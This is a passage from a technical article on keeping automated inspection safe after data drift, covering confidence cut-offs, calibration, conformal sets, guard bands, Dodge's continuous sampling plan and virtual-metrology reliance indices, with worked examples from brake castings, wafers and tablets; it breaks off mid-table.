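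The worn die that doubles the rate of familiar defects is an easier case, because the odds of a defect roughly double for every image. A plant that used to accept castings at a confidence of 0.98 should now require 0.99. Raising the cut-off is the right remedy here, and the engineer can calculate the new value without checking any new images, provided she knows the new defect rate and is sure that nothing else has changed.

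*ShiftGuard* (2026) describes the usual measures of calibration. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. To improve calibration, engineers often use Platt scaling, which passes each score through an S-shaped curve whose two parameters are fitted to images with known answers. Megahed and Chen tested this method on five manufacturing tasks with three models, and the Brier score improved in 13 of the 15 combinations.

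Calibration can go wrong when there are few images to fit the curve to, as one of their tasks shows. For metal pans there were only ten images per class, and the model had already used all of them. CLIP ranked the test pans almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but after Platt scaling its accuracy fell from 91% to 64%. It labelled all 39 good pans correctly and called 28 of the 39 defective ones good. A plant that has just changed alloys has much the same problem, because it has few new castings already known to be good or defective. Megahed and Chen also took their images under fairly stable conditions, so their results don't show how long a good calibration lasts.

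### The risk–coverage curve

The scores for the pans gave good rankings but bad probabilities, and the opposite can also happen. A model that gives every casting a score of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which castings to review.

A risk–coverage curve shows how useful the confidence scores are. An engineer sorts test castings from the highest score to the lowest and tries every cut-off. For each one, she plots risk (the error rate among automatic decisions) against coverage (the share of castings decided automatically). With good scores, the error rate stays near zero until coverage gets close to 100%, because the mistakes are all at the bottom of the list. If the scores are unrelated to the mistakes, the curve is flat, and raising the cut-off sends more castings to review without lowering the error rate.

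Only the order of the scores affects the curve. Platt scaling normally keeps that order, so it moves the cut-off but can't separate errors from correct answers any better than the original scores did. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, made the scores much better calibrated but brought the curve no closer to that of an ideal ordering. Training several networks and combining their answers did help, because that changes the order.

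After a drift flag, the model is probably less accurate on the new inputs, so some answers that used to be safe no longer are. If wrong answers still tend to score lower than right ones, raising the cut-off will remove more of the wrong ones, and the remaining automatic decisions may be as reliable as before. The case for a higher cut-off therefore depends on wrong answers tending to score lower, which the plant has seen on familiar castings but is assuming for unfamiliar ones.

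The evidence is not encouraging. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports tests on a toy data set distorted by increasing amounts and on cancer detection in tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The stronger the change, the further the results fell below what an ideal ordering of cases would achieve, and the paper describes the classifiers as "over-confidently wrong". It recommends pairing a confidence cut-off with a way to detect such changes. Neither test involved a factory, but the problem is not specific to the kinds of data tested.

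### A blurred camera and a hidden pore

Whether the premise holds on the brake line depends on what has changed. This table uses invented numbers to compare two cut-offs in three different hours. "Errors" are escapes and false rejects among the automatic decisions.

| | Held at 0.90 | Errors at 0.90 | Held at 0.97 | Errors at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 24 | 7 | 60 | 3 |
| Blurred camera | 480 | 12 | 960 | 3 |
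| Hidden pores | 24 | 27 | 60 | 23 |

When the camera image blurs, the model has less detail to work with and its confidence scores fall. The old cut-off then already holds 480 castings an hour for review, enough to occupy eight reviewers, and the higher one holds 960. Most of these castings are fine. The higher cut-off does keep errors out, but the plant can't sustain that much review for long. Wiping the lens would be a much better response.

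In the last row, the bright new surface hides pores in 20 castings an hour, and the model scores each of these castings 0.99 for "good". Raising the cut-off to 0.97 holds 36 more castings and catches four ordinary errors, but all 20 porous castings still get through. The reviewer now spends all their time on castings that were probably sound. A cut-off above 0.99 would hold the porous castings, but also nearly all the others, because most good castings score 0.99 too.

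*SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports both patterns in a single system. The system works on electron-microscope images that Yang and Wang deliberately blurred and made noisy. For each image, it chooses among the raw version and five restored ones, and uses its own risk score to decide whether to return that choice automatically or send the case to a person. A returned image counts as a serious failure if a defect detector then finds less than a quarter of the marked defect area.

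In the one training run that met its error limits, the software automatically returned 142 of 164 mildly degraded images and 124 of 154 moderately degraded ones. It returned only 2 of 128 severely degraded images, so people would have had to check nearly all of them. Yang and Wang also held back 67 images with defect shapes that were new to the system. The three training runs with a usable cut-off automatically returned 33% to 55% of these images, and 81% to 90% of those returned were serious failures. The same runs failed on 2% to 11% of familiar shapes, so a low risk score was no longer a sign of safety when the shapes were new.

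The comparison slightly favors blur over new shapes, because the images used to set the cut-off included all three levels of blur. The system had therefore already learned to link severe blur with errors. A plant can likewise include images taken through dirty lenses or under dim lamps in its tests, but it can't include a defect nobody has seen.

### RobustDefect-LLM: 237 reviews for two errors

*RobustDefect-LLM*, the steel-defect prototype from August 2026, let the model classify only 12% of its test images automatically, even though the images were familiar and 99.26% of the answers were right.

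| Score | Images | Average score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 0.51 | 12 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0.80 | 223 |
| 0.90 or higher | 33 | 0.93 | 33 |

The 237 reviews caught two errors, or one for every 118.5 reviews. With a cut-off of 0.60, people would have reviewed only the 14 images with the lowest scores and still caught both errors, or one for every seven reviews. The model would have decided the other 95% of the images. But that cut-off is easy to choose once the answers are known, and two errors are very few to base it on.

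The ranking worked here. If scores were unrelated to errors, both errors would have fallen among the 14 lowest scores only about once in 400 tries. But the calibration was poor, and unusually, the scores were too low. The middle group had an average score of 0.80 and no mistakes. With calibrated scores, many of those images would have passed the same cut-off.

The prototype's other rule, that the top answer must beat the runner-up by at least 0.10, held no additional images, and it never could have, because the probabilities add up to 1. A top score of 0.90 or more leaves at most 0.10 for the runner-up, so the gap is always at least 0.80.

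The collection has a larger limitation for inspection because every image shows a defect. The model had to distinguish between defect types, such as scratches and pits, but never had to decide whether a piece of steel was sound. Both of its errors confused one defect type with another, so the test doesn't measure how often it would pass defective parts as sound, the kind of error that matters on the brake line.

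On the developers' degraded images, accuracy fell to 33.70% at the strongest setting and 38.52% at the middle one, where 166 of the 270 answers were wrong. *RobustDefect-LLM* gives coverage only for the clean images, so it doesn't show how many of those wrong answers would have gone to a reviewer. If the confidence scores fell along with the accuracy, the 0.90 cut-off would have sent almost every answer to a reviewer, making the system safe but useless. If the scores stayed high, the system would have acted on wrong answers. The model had already calculated these scores, and any test on degraded images ought to report them alongside the accuracy.

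### How many correct decisions prove a cut-off

All 33 of the prototype's automatic decisions were right, but 33 decisions are too few to rule out an error rate of more than 10%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for accuracy above the cut-off is 89.43%. A model with that true accuracy would still get 33 in a row right 2.5% of the time.

Such intervals are called exact binomial bounds. They treat each automatic decision as a draw with the same unknown chance of error. The upper bound is the highest error rate that remains plausible given the errors observed. When n decisions contain no errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound has a simple form:

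Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies it to castings that the model has accepted and the plant then X-rays, assuming the X-ray misses no defects. The brake plant normally X-rays one casting in 200, or six an hour, and could raise that to one in 20.

| To show an error rate below | Correct decisions needed, with no errors | Time at 6 X-rays an hour | Time at 60 X-rays an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
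| 15% | 19 | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 10 days | 25 hours |

Only the last row is strict enough for brakes. Because 1% of castings are defective, a model that accepted every casting would have a 1% error rate and could pass the 2% test.

To set a cut-off this way, engineers need two batches of images with known answers, one for choosing the cut-off and one for testing it. Yang and Wang used about 30% of their images to choose the cut-off and 70% to test it, with a limit of 15% on each of two kinds of failure. In the run that passed, 14 of 158 accepted images with defects were serious failures, a rate of 9% with an upper bound of 13.5%. Another run failed because of false alarms, with 15 among 133 accepted images. The observed rate of 11% was within the limit, but the upper bound of 16.8% was not.

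Only one of the five training runs passed both tests. A much simpler system that always enlarged the image by a standard method, bicubic interpolation, passed in three of five. Yang and Wang warn against deploying whichever run passes. Each test allows a 10% chance of passing a system that is over the limit, and choosing a passing run from five could raise that chance to as much as 50%. The same applies to a shift manager who tries five cut-offs on one set of castings and keeps the one that looks safe.

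The bounds also assume that the images are independent of one another and come from the same population as the images the model will face later. Independence is doubtful in most factories. If 149 castings come from one melt, they share its characteristics and provide far less evidence than 149 independent castings would. Drift violates the second assumption. The run that had passed with a bound of 13.5% was one of the three that failed on more than 80% of accepted images with new defect shapes. Its bound was calculated correctly but applied only to the population before the drift.

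### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction is another way to set cut-offs from held-out images. It produces a set of answers instead of one, and the set should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. In the usual version, an engineer takes images not used in training and, for each one, records 1 minus the score the model gave the correct answer. With 99 images and a target of 95%, she uses the 95th smallest number as the cut-off.

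Suppose it is 0.60. For a new casting, the software keeps every answer with a score of at least 0.40. If the scores are 0.97 for "good" and 0.03 for "defective", the software keeps only "good", and the plant can decide the casting automatically. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the software keeps both answers, and the casting goes to the reviewer. The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it doesn't treat them as probabilities.

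But the 95% target applies to all castings together, so the errors may be concentrated in the automatic decisions or in one class. If the software keeps both possible answers for 500 of 1,000 castings, the right answer is always included for those, and all 50 permitted errors may fall among the 500 it decides automatically, which is a 10% error rate. If 1% of castings are defective, the software could call every defective casting good and still meet the target. Setting a separate cut-off for each class fixes this second problem, but with a 95% target, setting the cut-off for the defective class takes at least 19 defective castings.

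*Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) also gives reviewers a set of answers, but with a fixed cut-off of 0.95 instead of a conformal one. When a wafer's score is lower, the software offers the two likeliest defect types if their shapes are easy to confuse, and otherwise sends the wafer for full review. It always sends the wafer for full review if one of the two candidates is "no pattern", a sensible precaution because a mistake there could hide a defect altogether. The developers used the same cut-off for every network they tested, although the error rate above it may differ between networks.

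Conformal methods need held-out and future images to be interchangeable, so drift undermines them too. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compared several approaches on decision models built from two small language models, using inputs shifted in nine ways. Conformal sets gave a single answer most often, for 54% of shifted inputs with one model and 74% with the other. Of those answers, 24.5% and 12.1% were wrong, well over the limit.

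Cut-offs with a binomial-style guarantee had the opposite problem. At a 5% error limit, most runs produced no cut-off that could be certified on familiar data, and coverage of the shifted inputs was 0% and 1.4%. At a 10% limit, one approach answered 38% of the shifted inputs with an average error rate of 6.4%, but it exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests. The tests did not use factory images, but in a plant, low coverage would fill the human review queue and too many errors would let defects through.

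### Setting a new cut-off after drift

If the old cut-off no longer fits, the plant could set a new one from the new castings. Unlabelled images are plentiful, at 1,200 an hour, but they may not be enough to set the cut-off.

Unlabelled images of the new inputs are generally not enough to set a conformal cut-off, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows. Suppose a line inspecting brake castings switches to a new alloy, and pale dots appear in the images. The dots might be harmless surface pits or the mouths of real pores. The right cut-off depends on which they are, but the images would be the same either way, so taking more of them wouldn't help. Somebody has to cut open or X-ray some castings to find out.

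The exception is a change whose form the plant has verified. The worn die was one example, because each class looked the same as before and only their proportions had changed. Another is a change in the mix of familiar images, as when the line makes more of one brake model and less of another. An engineer can then reweight the old labelled images to match the new mix. This doesn't work for a surface that has never appeared before, because there are no old images of it to reweight. A drift flag doesn't show which kind of change has happened, so a plant that uses a label-free method depends on an engineer to diagnose the change correctly.

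Plants can also prepare cut-offs for unfamiliar inputs in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* sets a second cut-off using labelled data that stand in for a future shift, and applies it to shifted inputs whenever it is stricter than the ordinary one. In its tests, the second cut-off was never stricter at the 5% limit, so it made no difference there. At limits of 10% and 20%, it was stricter in one to three of the three runs. The method depends on how closely the stand-in data match the real shift. A brake plant could photograph labelled castings under a dim lamp or through a smeared lens to find the cut-off each condition requires, but it would have trouble imitating the next supplier's alloy.

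When labels are scarce, the reviewer should still spend part of her time on a random sample of castings that the model would accept, even though she would find more errors among castings with the lowest confidence scores. She needs that sample to tell whether the higher cut-off helps.

### Sending every unfamiliar input to review

A confidence cut-off holds items that the model classifies with low confidence, which Hu calls an ambiguity reject. An older idea, which Hu calls a distance reject, is to hold items that are unlike the training data, whatever their score. A distance reject uses a measure of unfamiliarity, such as T², Q or the distance between image features, instead of a confidence cut-off. It doesn't rely on wrong answers having lower scores, so it can hold the porous castings that the model classifies as good with a score of 0.99, as long as their bright surface makes them measurably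 different from the training images.

In ordinary production, with limits at 99%, T² and Q together flag at most about 24 normal castings an hour. The reviewer can check these and the 24 that the model already holds, with some time to spare. This is a good way to catch the occasional casting from a stray ingot.

After a complete change of alloy, every casting is unfamiliar, and the rule sends all 1,200 an hour to a person who can check 60. The rack, which has room for 300 castings, fills in about 16 minutes. The rule also misses any defect that leaves the image looking normal, such as brittleness from a heat-treatment fault. Raising the confidence cut-off doesn't help with these defects, because both rules use the same photograph. To catch them, the plant needs evidence from another source.

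## Stricter checks on the product itself

The plant can also check the castings themselves more strictly, regardless of the model's score. It can accept a narrower range of measurements, inspect more castings by another method, or replace a model's estimate with a measurement.

### Guard bands

Suppose a second model on the brake line estimates the diameter of a bolt hole from the camera image. The specification allows the diameter to be up to 0.05 mm above or below its target. The estimate has an uncertainty of 0.01 mm, meaning the true diameter is within 0.01 mm of the estimate about 95% of the time. A hole with an estimated deviation of 0.049 mm could easily be out of specification.

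A guard band is a margin inside the specification limit that allows for this uncertainty:

Acceptance limit = specification limit − guard band = 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 mm

The plant then accepts only holes with estimates within ±0.04 mm. If drift doubles the uncertainty to 0.02 mm, the accepted range shrinks to ±0.03 mm. The specification stays at ±0.05 mm, but the plant requires stronger evidence that a hole meets it.

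The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) explains the reasoning in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to measurement and conformity. The uncertainty of 0.01 mm is twice the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are normally distributed, a part measured exactly at the acceptance limit has at most a 2.3% chance of being out of specification, and a part measured further inside has a lower chance. Without a guard band, a part measured exactly at the specification limit has a 50% chance of being outside it. The international standard ISO 14253-1 uses a margin equal to the uncertainty by default. If the brake plant kept its limit at ±0.04 mm after the uncertainty had doubled, the 2.3% chance would rise to 16%.

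A drift flag doesn't show how uncertain the model's estimates have become. An engineer could find out by measuring about 30 of the new castings on a coordinate measuring machine, which touches the part with a probe, and comparing the results with the model's estimates. Her answer will depend on which sources of uncertainty she includes. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024), the equipment company Körber Pharma warned that people have often judged process models only by how precisely the data determine the model. This leaves out ordinary variation in the process and the measurements, so the predictions look better than they are.

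Körber also criticised the habit of setting acceptance limits at a multiple of the standard deviation of existing data, because a more variable process then gets wider limits. If a plant recalculated its limits this way using data from drifting castings, it would loosen the limits it meant to tighten.

### Trading escapes for false rejects

A guard band costs more when more parts are close to the limit. In this example, the true deviations are normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, which puts about 15 of the 1,200 castings an hour out of specification.

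| Uncertainty | Accepted estimates | Escapes per hour | False rejects per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | ±0.05 mm (no guard band) | 2.9 | 6 |
| 0.01 mm | ±0.04 mm | 0.07 | 48 |
| 0.02 mm | ±0.04 mm | 1.1 | 75 |
| 0.02 mm | ±0.03 mm | 0.12 | 201 |

The ordinary guard band reduces escapes from three an hour to one every 14 hours, but the plant rejects 42 more good castings an hour. After the uncertainty doubles, the wider band keeps escapes to about one every eight hours, but the plant then rejects a sixth of its output, even though the castings are no worse than before.

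OIML works through a milder case in which a machine makes 10% of its resistors out of tolerance. With a guard band of only a quarter of the uncertainty, an inspector who tests 100 resistors accepts 84, including one bad one. The 16 rejects include seven good ones.

The band can be narrower than the uncertainty. In another of OIML's examples, a maker of ball bearings wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection. A band of 0.65 times the uncertainty is enough because few bearings are near the limit. The maker still rejects good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of its output. The calculation depends on how the bearings vary, which the maker learned by measuring a large sample beforehand. After drift, that knowledge may be out of date, so the full band is safer until someone measures the new parts.

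A plant can also put a margin outside the limit, so that it rejects a part only on strong evidence. In OIML's example, police need a radar reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h. The brake plant could accept estimates within ±0.04 mm, reject those beyond ±0.06 mm and have someone measure the rest with a better gauge. That would save most of the good castings, but it would require about 58 extra measurements an hour. With the doubled uncertainty and limits of ±0.03 and ±0.07 mm, it would require 214. If each measurement takes the reviewer a minute, even 58 are too many, because she already has 24 castings an hour to check.

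It may be better to stop using the model's estimate when its uncertainty gets too large. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, lists a rule in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that lets a laboratory use the specification limits without a guard band only while the uncertainty stays below a ceiling. OIML describes a ceiling of one third of the permitted error for checking measuring instruments. By that ratio, the brake plant could use the estimate at an uncertainty of 0.01 mm but not at 0.02 mm, since a third of 0.05 mm is about 0.017 mm.

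### Why a guard band doesn't correct a bias

All these calculations assume that errors are as likely to be positive as negative. OIML explicitly assumes that the person measuring has already corrected every significant systematic error they recognise, but a new alloy can introduce one that nobody has recognised yet.

Suppose glare from the bright metal makes every hole look 0.02 mm smaller, while the random error stays the same. A hole that is 0.06 mm too large is now measured as only 0.04 mm too large. With the ordinary guard band, about five defective castings an hour pass inspection, which is more than would pass with no guard band and no bias. The inspection also rejects about 192 good castings an hour, mostly ones with holes slightly below the target size that now look too small.

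Narrowing the range to ±0.03 mm would reduce the escapes to about 1.5 an hour and raise the false rejects to about 372. A narrow enough range can compensate for any bias, but choosing it requires knowing the bias, which could then be subtracted instead. Subtracting the 0.02 mm bias here returns the line to 0.07 escapes and 48 false rejects an hour.

Repeating the measurement with the same camera doesn't help, because the glare shifts every repeat by the same amount. A different instrument reveals the bias quickly. If an engineer measures ten castings on the coordinate measuring machine, the average difference from the model's estimates has a standard deviation of 0.0016 mm, so a bias of 0.02 mm is obvious. The plant should make this comparison before it changes the guard band.

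### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A plant can't set a guard band for pores and cracks as it can for a diameter, so it has to inspect for them. In 1943, H. F. Dodge published a plan for deciding how many units to inspect on a moving line. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) summarises the rule. An inspector checks every unit until a chosen number in a row, i, have no defect. Then she checks only a fraction, f. As soon as she finds a defect, she goes back to checking every unit.

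The long-run share of castings the inspector checks follows from the average length of each phase. Assume that each casting has the same chance p of being defective, that she picks castings at random when sampling, and that she never misses a defect.

During full inspection, she counts good castings and starts again whenever she finds a bad one. Each attempt at i in a row lasts (1 − (1−p)^i)/p castings on average, and succeeds with probability (1−p)^i. She therefore needs 1/(1−p)^i attempts on average, which gives

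Castings per period of full inspection = (1 − (1−p)^i) / (p(1−p)^i)

During sampling, a casting is both defective and in the sample with probability fp, so the average period lasts 1/(fp) castings. She inspects a fraction f of them, or 1/p. Dividing the castings inspected in both phases by all the castings made in both phases, and simplifying, gives

Average fraction inspected = f / (f + (1−f)(1−p)^i)

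If the plant replaces every defective casting the inspector finds with a good one, the outgoing defect rate is p times the fraction not inspected. These are the results for i = 100 and f = 5%:

| Incoming defect rate | Castings per period of full inspection | Castings per period of sampling | Fraction inspected | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 20,000 | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 173 | 2,000 | 12.6% | 0.87% |
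| 3% | 668 | 667 | 53% | 1.42% |
| 5% | 3,358 | 400 | 90% | 0.51% |

The outgoing defect rate peaks at about 1.5%, when roughly 2.5% of the castings reaching the inspector are defective. As the incoming rate rises further, she does full inspections so often that the outgoing rate falls. The peak is called the average outgoing quality limit. It is a long-run average, so a particular pallet can be much worse.

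A limit of 1.5% is no use for brakes, since only 1% of the castings the line makes are defective. To lower the limit to about 0.1% with the same sampling fraction, the inspector would need about 1,500 good castings in a row. If she applied the plan to castings the camera had already accepted, about one in a thousand of which are defective, she would inspect 19% of them, or roughly 230 an hour. The check would then tighten when more defects got past the camera, without needing a drift flag.

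It doesn't tighten at once, though. Each defective casting that arrives during 5% sampling has a one-in-20 chance of being in the sample, so on average 19 escape before the inspector finds one. That average is the same at any defect rate, but the 19 escapes take about 20 minutes if the rate jumps to 5% and about 17 hours at 0.1%. A drift flag is useful because the plant can return to full inspection when the flag is raised, instead of waiting for the inspector to find a defect.

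The plant also has to be able to inspect every casting. If it can X-ray 60 an hour, finding a hundred good ones in a row takes at least an hour and 40 minutes. In the meantime, the line has to slow to a twentieth of its normal speed or let castings pile up. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, adds that Dodge's plan applies only to properties an inspector can check without destroying the unit. The plant therefore can't use the plan to check for brittleness if the only test breaks the casting.

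### When defects arrive in bursts

The 1.5% limit assumes statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant chance of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Drift means the chance is changing, so a plant is most likely to rely on the plan when its main assumption has failed.

Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, though a higher one than Dodge's. In an extreme case, a line makes only good castings during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. Each cycle then has 100 good castings followed by an average of 20 defective ones, of which 19 escape. The outgoing defect rate is 19 in 120, or 15.8%, about ten times Dodge's limit.

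No real line behaves like that, but a milder version is plausible. If a furnace runs too cool only at night and the inspector counts her hundred good castings every morning, inspection will be relaxed before the next bad batch arrives. Derman and colleagues studied different rules for what the inspector does after finding a defect during sampling, and worked out the limits for each without assuming that the process is in control.

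### When the inspection misses defects

The other weak assumption is that inspection finds every defect. If it finds only 80% of them, the inspector misses a fifth of the defects in the castings she checks. She also returns to sampling too early, because some of the castings she passed were defective. In the formula for the fraction inspected, 0.8p replaces p.

| Incoming defect rate | Outgoing rate, perfect inspection | Outgoing rate, 80% of defects found |
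|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87% | 0.92% |
| 3% | 1.42% | 2.10% |
| 5% | 0.51% | 1.97% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 2.04% |
| 20% | almost 0 | 4.0% |

At an incoming rate of 1% the difference is small. But when quality is very bad, the imperfect inspection lets through a fifth of all defects even if the inspector checks every casting, so the outgoing rate keeps rising with the incoming rate and no longer has a useful upper limit. The plan gives no protection against a kind of defect that the inspection can't detect. If a hundred brittle castings have clean X-rays, the inspector counts them as good and goes back to sampling.

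False alarms have the opposite effect, because each one sends the inspector back to full inspection. If 0.1% of castings are defective but she wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, she inspects about 14% of the output instead of 5.5%. After a change of alloy, an inspector who isn't used to the new surface could easily make both kinds of error.

### Virtual metrology and the reliance index

Chip makers have the same trouble inspecting everything. A wafer goes through hundreds of processes, and Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *A virtual metrology system for semiconductor manufacturing*, call it unrealistic to measure every wafer after each one because that would add too much production time. Virtual metrology estimates the missing measurements from sensor readings, and *Developing the Keep-Important-Samples Scheme* describes it as a way to turn sampling inspection into real-time inspection of everything.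 That description overstates what the method does, because most of the measurements are still estimates, and if the model drifts, they could be wrong for every wafer.

Fan-Tien Cheng's group at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan has spent years studying when to trust the estimate. In *Evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2008) proposed a reliance index between 0 and 1, with a threshold below which the estimate needs further examination. A related patent, *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system in product manufacturing*, gives the details.

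An engineer trains two different kinds of model on the same wafers. In the patent's main example, a neural network makes the estimate and a multiple regression, which adds up weighted sensor readings, serves as the reference. For each new wafer, the software draws a normal curve around each model's estimate, and the index is the area where the curves overlap. If the estimates are d standard deviations apart, then

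Reliance index = 2 × (1 − Φ(d/2))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Suppose a film is 1,000 nanometres thick on average, with a standard deviation of 25. If the two estimates differ by 10 nanometres, the index is 0.84, and if they differ by 40, it is 0.42. The engineer sets the threshold by choosing the largest error she can tolerate. A 3% error is 30 nanometres, which corresponds to an index of 0.55, so the plant would trust the estimate in the first case but not in the second.

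The reliance index is separate from a confidence score, but it isn't independent evidence about the wafer, because both models learned from the same data and can be wrong at the same time.

### The global similarity index

Cheng's group added a global similarity index partly to compensate for using a second model in place of a true measurement. The index is the Mahalanobis distance between a wafer's sensor readings and those of the training wafers, so a high value means the wafer is dissimilar, despite the name. It plays the same role as T-squared on the brake line. *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system in product manufacturing* sets the default threshold at two to three times the highest value among the training wafers. The patent combines the two indices into four coloured lights.

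| | Familiar sensor readings | Unfamiliar sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | Green: trust the estimate | Blue: check the unusual readings before trusting it |
| Models disagree | Yellow: the estimate may be wrong, or the reference model may be | Red: don't trust the estimate |

When the distance is too large, the software also ranks the sensor readings by how many standard deviations each is from its average, so an engineer can see which to check first.

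The patent's example uses 24 sensor parameters and 100 training wafers. The next 25 wafers came in one cassette. The plant measured the first to adjust the models, and the software estimated the other 24. It gave 21 of those a green light, one a blue light and two a red light. On one of the red wafers, the thirteenth parameter was the furthest from normal.

Zeng's *Evaluating Reliance Level of a Virtual Metrology System* reports an example on etching equipment at a Taiwanese chip foundry and concludes that the method is applicable to production equipment. Nobody had measured the 24 wafers in the example, so it shows that the lights can pick out unusual wafers, but not that the red estimates were wrong or the green ones right. To judge the method as a safeguard, a plant would want to know how often the estimate for a green wafer has a large error, which requires measuring green wafers.

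A green light also doesn't rule out the most awkward kind of drift, in which the relationship between the sensor readings and the product changes. Suppose deposits build up inside an etching chamber until the groove comes out shallower at the same sensor readings. The readings still look familiar, and both models apply the relationship they learned when the chamber was clean, so they agree on the wrong depth and the light stays green.

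### How the indices trigger a real measurement

Plants usually measure one wafer in every N, often one in 25. Cheng, Hsieh and colleagues' early scheme for deciding which wafers to measure used a fixed, manually set rate. In *Automated sampling decision scheme for the AVM system* (2016), they point out that such a rate can't rise when the estimates get worse, and their newer scheme adjusts it.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Metrology sampling method with sampling rate decision scheme*, set out the rules in another patent. The software compares each real measurement with the estimate for that wafer. For a machine that deposits thin films, the patent suggests these limits:

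- If two wafers have errors above 1.08%, or the average error reaches 0.70%, the plant measures more often.
- If five wafers have an average error below 0.70% and none reaches 0.92%, it measures less often.
- In between, it keeps the current rate.

Maintenance, a repair or a changed recipe also returns the plant to its default rate if it has been measuring less often than that.

These rules use data only from measured wafers. When the plant measures one wafer in 25, two large errors take at least 26 wafers to appear, and usually more. The software calculates the two indices for every wafer, so they cover the gaps between measurements. If a wafer has a high similarity index or a low reliance index, and a set number of wafers just before it did too, the plant measures it immediately instead of waiting for the twenty-fifth. Requiring several in a row avoids measuring every odd wafer, but a single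 bad wafer can then go unmeasured.

One of the patent's rules would be a mistake in a safety fallback. The software skips measuring a wafer if a separate check finds that its sensor data are abnormal. This suits a scheme that uses measurements to update the model, since pairing a true thickness with faulty sensor data would train the model on a false relationship. But the abnormal data may be correct, and the process may really have gone wrong. A plant that wants to protect its customers should measure that wafer and keep the result out of the training data.

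The patent aims to reduce the number of measurements while keeping the estimates accurate. Nduhura-Munga et al. (2013), in *Literature Review on Sampling Techniques in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe similar goals for sampling in general, which are to measure less without adding risk and still catch problems as fast as possible. Kang and Kang (2017), in *An intelligent virtual metrology system with adaptive update for semiconductor manufacturing*, state that more frequent updates make the estimates more accurate but require more real measurements.

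Updating seems to work when measurements are available. Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt (2012), in *Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process*, compared several approaches on data from an industrial etching chamber. Their best local models, which used a moving window of data, gave useful estimates across several maintenance events and many thousands of wafers. A drift flag is therefore a reason to measure more wafers even if every one turns out to be good, because the plant needs the new measurements to repair the model.

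A real measurement may come too late if a controller has already acted on the estimate. In *Run-to-Run Control Utilizing Virtual Metrology With Reliance Index*, Kao, Cheng and colleagues (2013) wrote that a key obstacle to using virtual metrology in such controllers was the inability to account for an estimate's reliability. They added the reliance index to the control loop. A controller with the index can give less weight to a doubtful estimate, or keep its last setting until a real measurement arrives.

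### Releasing medicines by spectrum

Tablet makers can estimate quality in much the same way. A near-infrared instrument shines light on a tablet and records how much it absorbs at each wavelength. A model fitted to tablets with known contents converts that spectrum into an estimate of the dose. If the estimates are good enough, the company can use them to release a batch without waiting for laboratory results.

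Other models predict properties that no instrument on the line can measure. At the European Medicines Agency's meeting, the Research Center Pharmaceutical Engineering presented a system for a line that turns powder into tablets continuously. The system estimates the drug concentration in wet granules and predicts from process data how a finished tablet will dissolve. The aim is to discard bad material early and adjust the process to make less of it. In trials with deliberate disturbances, the centre reported less waste and steadier operation than under the line's standard controls. It also asked for guidance on maintaining such models as incoming materials vary, which would cause drift.

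Suppose a new supplier's filler powder holds more moisture. Water absorbs near-infrared light strongly, so the spectra change even if the dose does not. The software can compare each spectrum with the calibration set using the T-squared and Q statistics. If the spectrum is out of range, the company should ignore the estimated dose, even if it is exactly 100% of the target. It can instead send tablets to a laboratory, where a chemist dissolves them, separates the ingredients by liquid chromatography and measures the drug directly. There is usually time for this because the batch is still in the warehouse.

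An out-of-range spectrum leaves the company without a valid result, so laboratory testing should provide one. If the spectrum is in range and the model estimates a dose of 85%, the company has a valid failure and should investigate it. Sending more tablets to the laboratory in the hope of a pass would let the company choose whichever test gave the better answer.

Laboratory tests are accurate, but they cover only a few tablets. If 1% of the tablets have the wrong dose, a random sample of ten has less than a 10% chance of containing one. The company should therefore draw the sample from the part of the batch with unfamiliar spectra. Testing only flagged batches could also miss drift. A different binder, for example, might slow the release of the drug without changing the readings that the model uses, so the laboratory has to test some batches with ordinary readings too.

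*Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes systems of this kind in which operators confirm the model's output before anyone acts on it. Operators can notice a faulty sensor or an implausible value, but their confirmation can't replace a dissolution test, because they can't see how fast a tablet will dissolve.

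Even laboratory tests may rely on trained models. The programme of the same European meeting included talks on using AI to interpret chromatography results and to read culture plates for microbes. These uses call for the same caution as AI that interprets CT images of castings.

### Choosing a check

The three approaches differ most in how much they still depend on the model that has drifted.

| | Guard band | Dodge's plan | Real measurement |
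|---|---|---|---|
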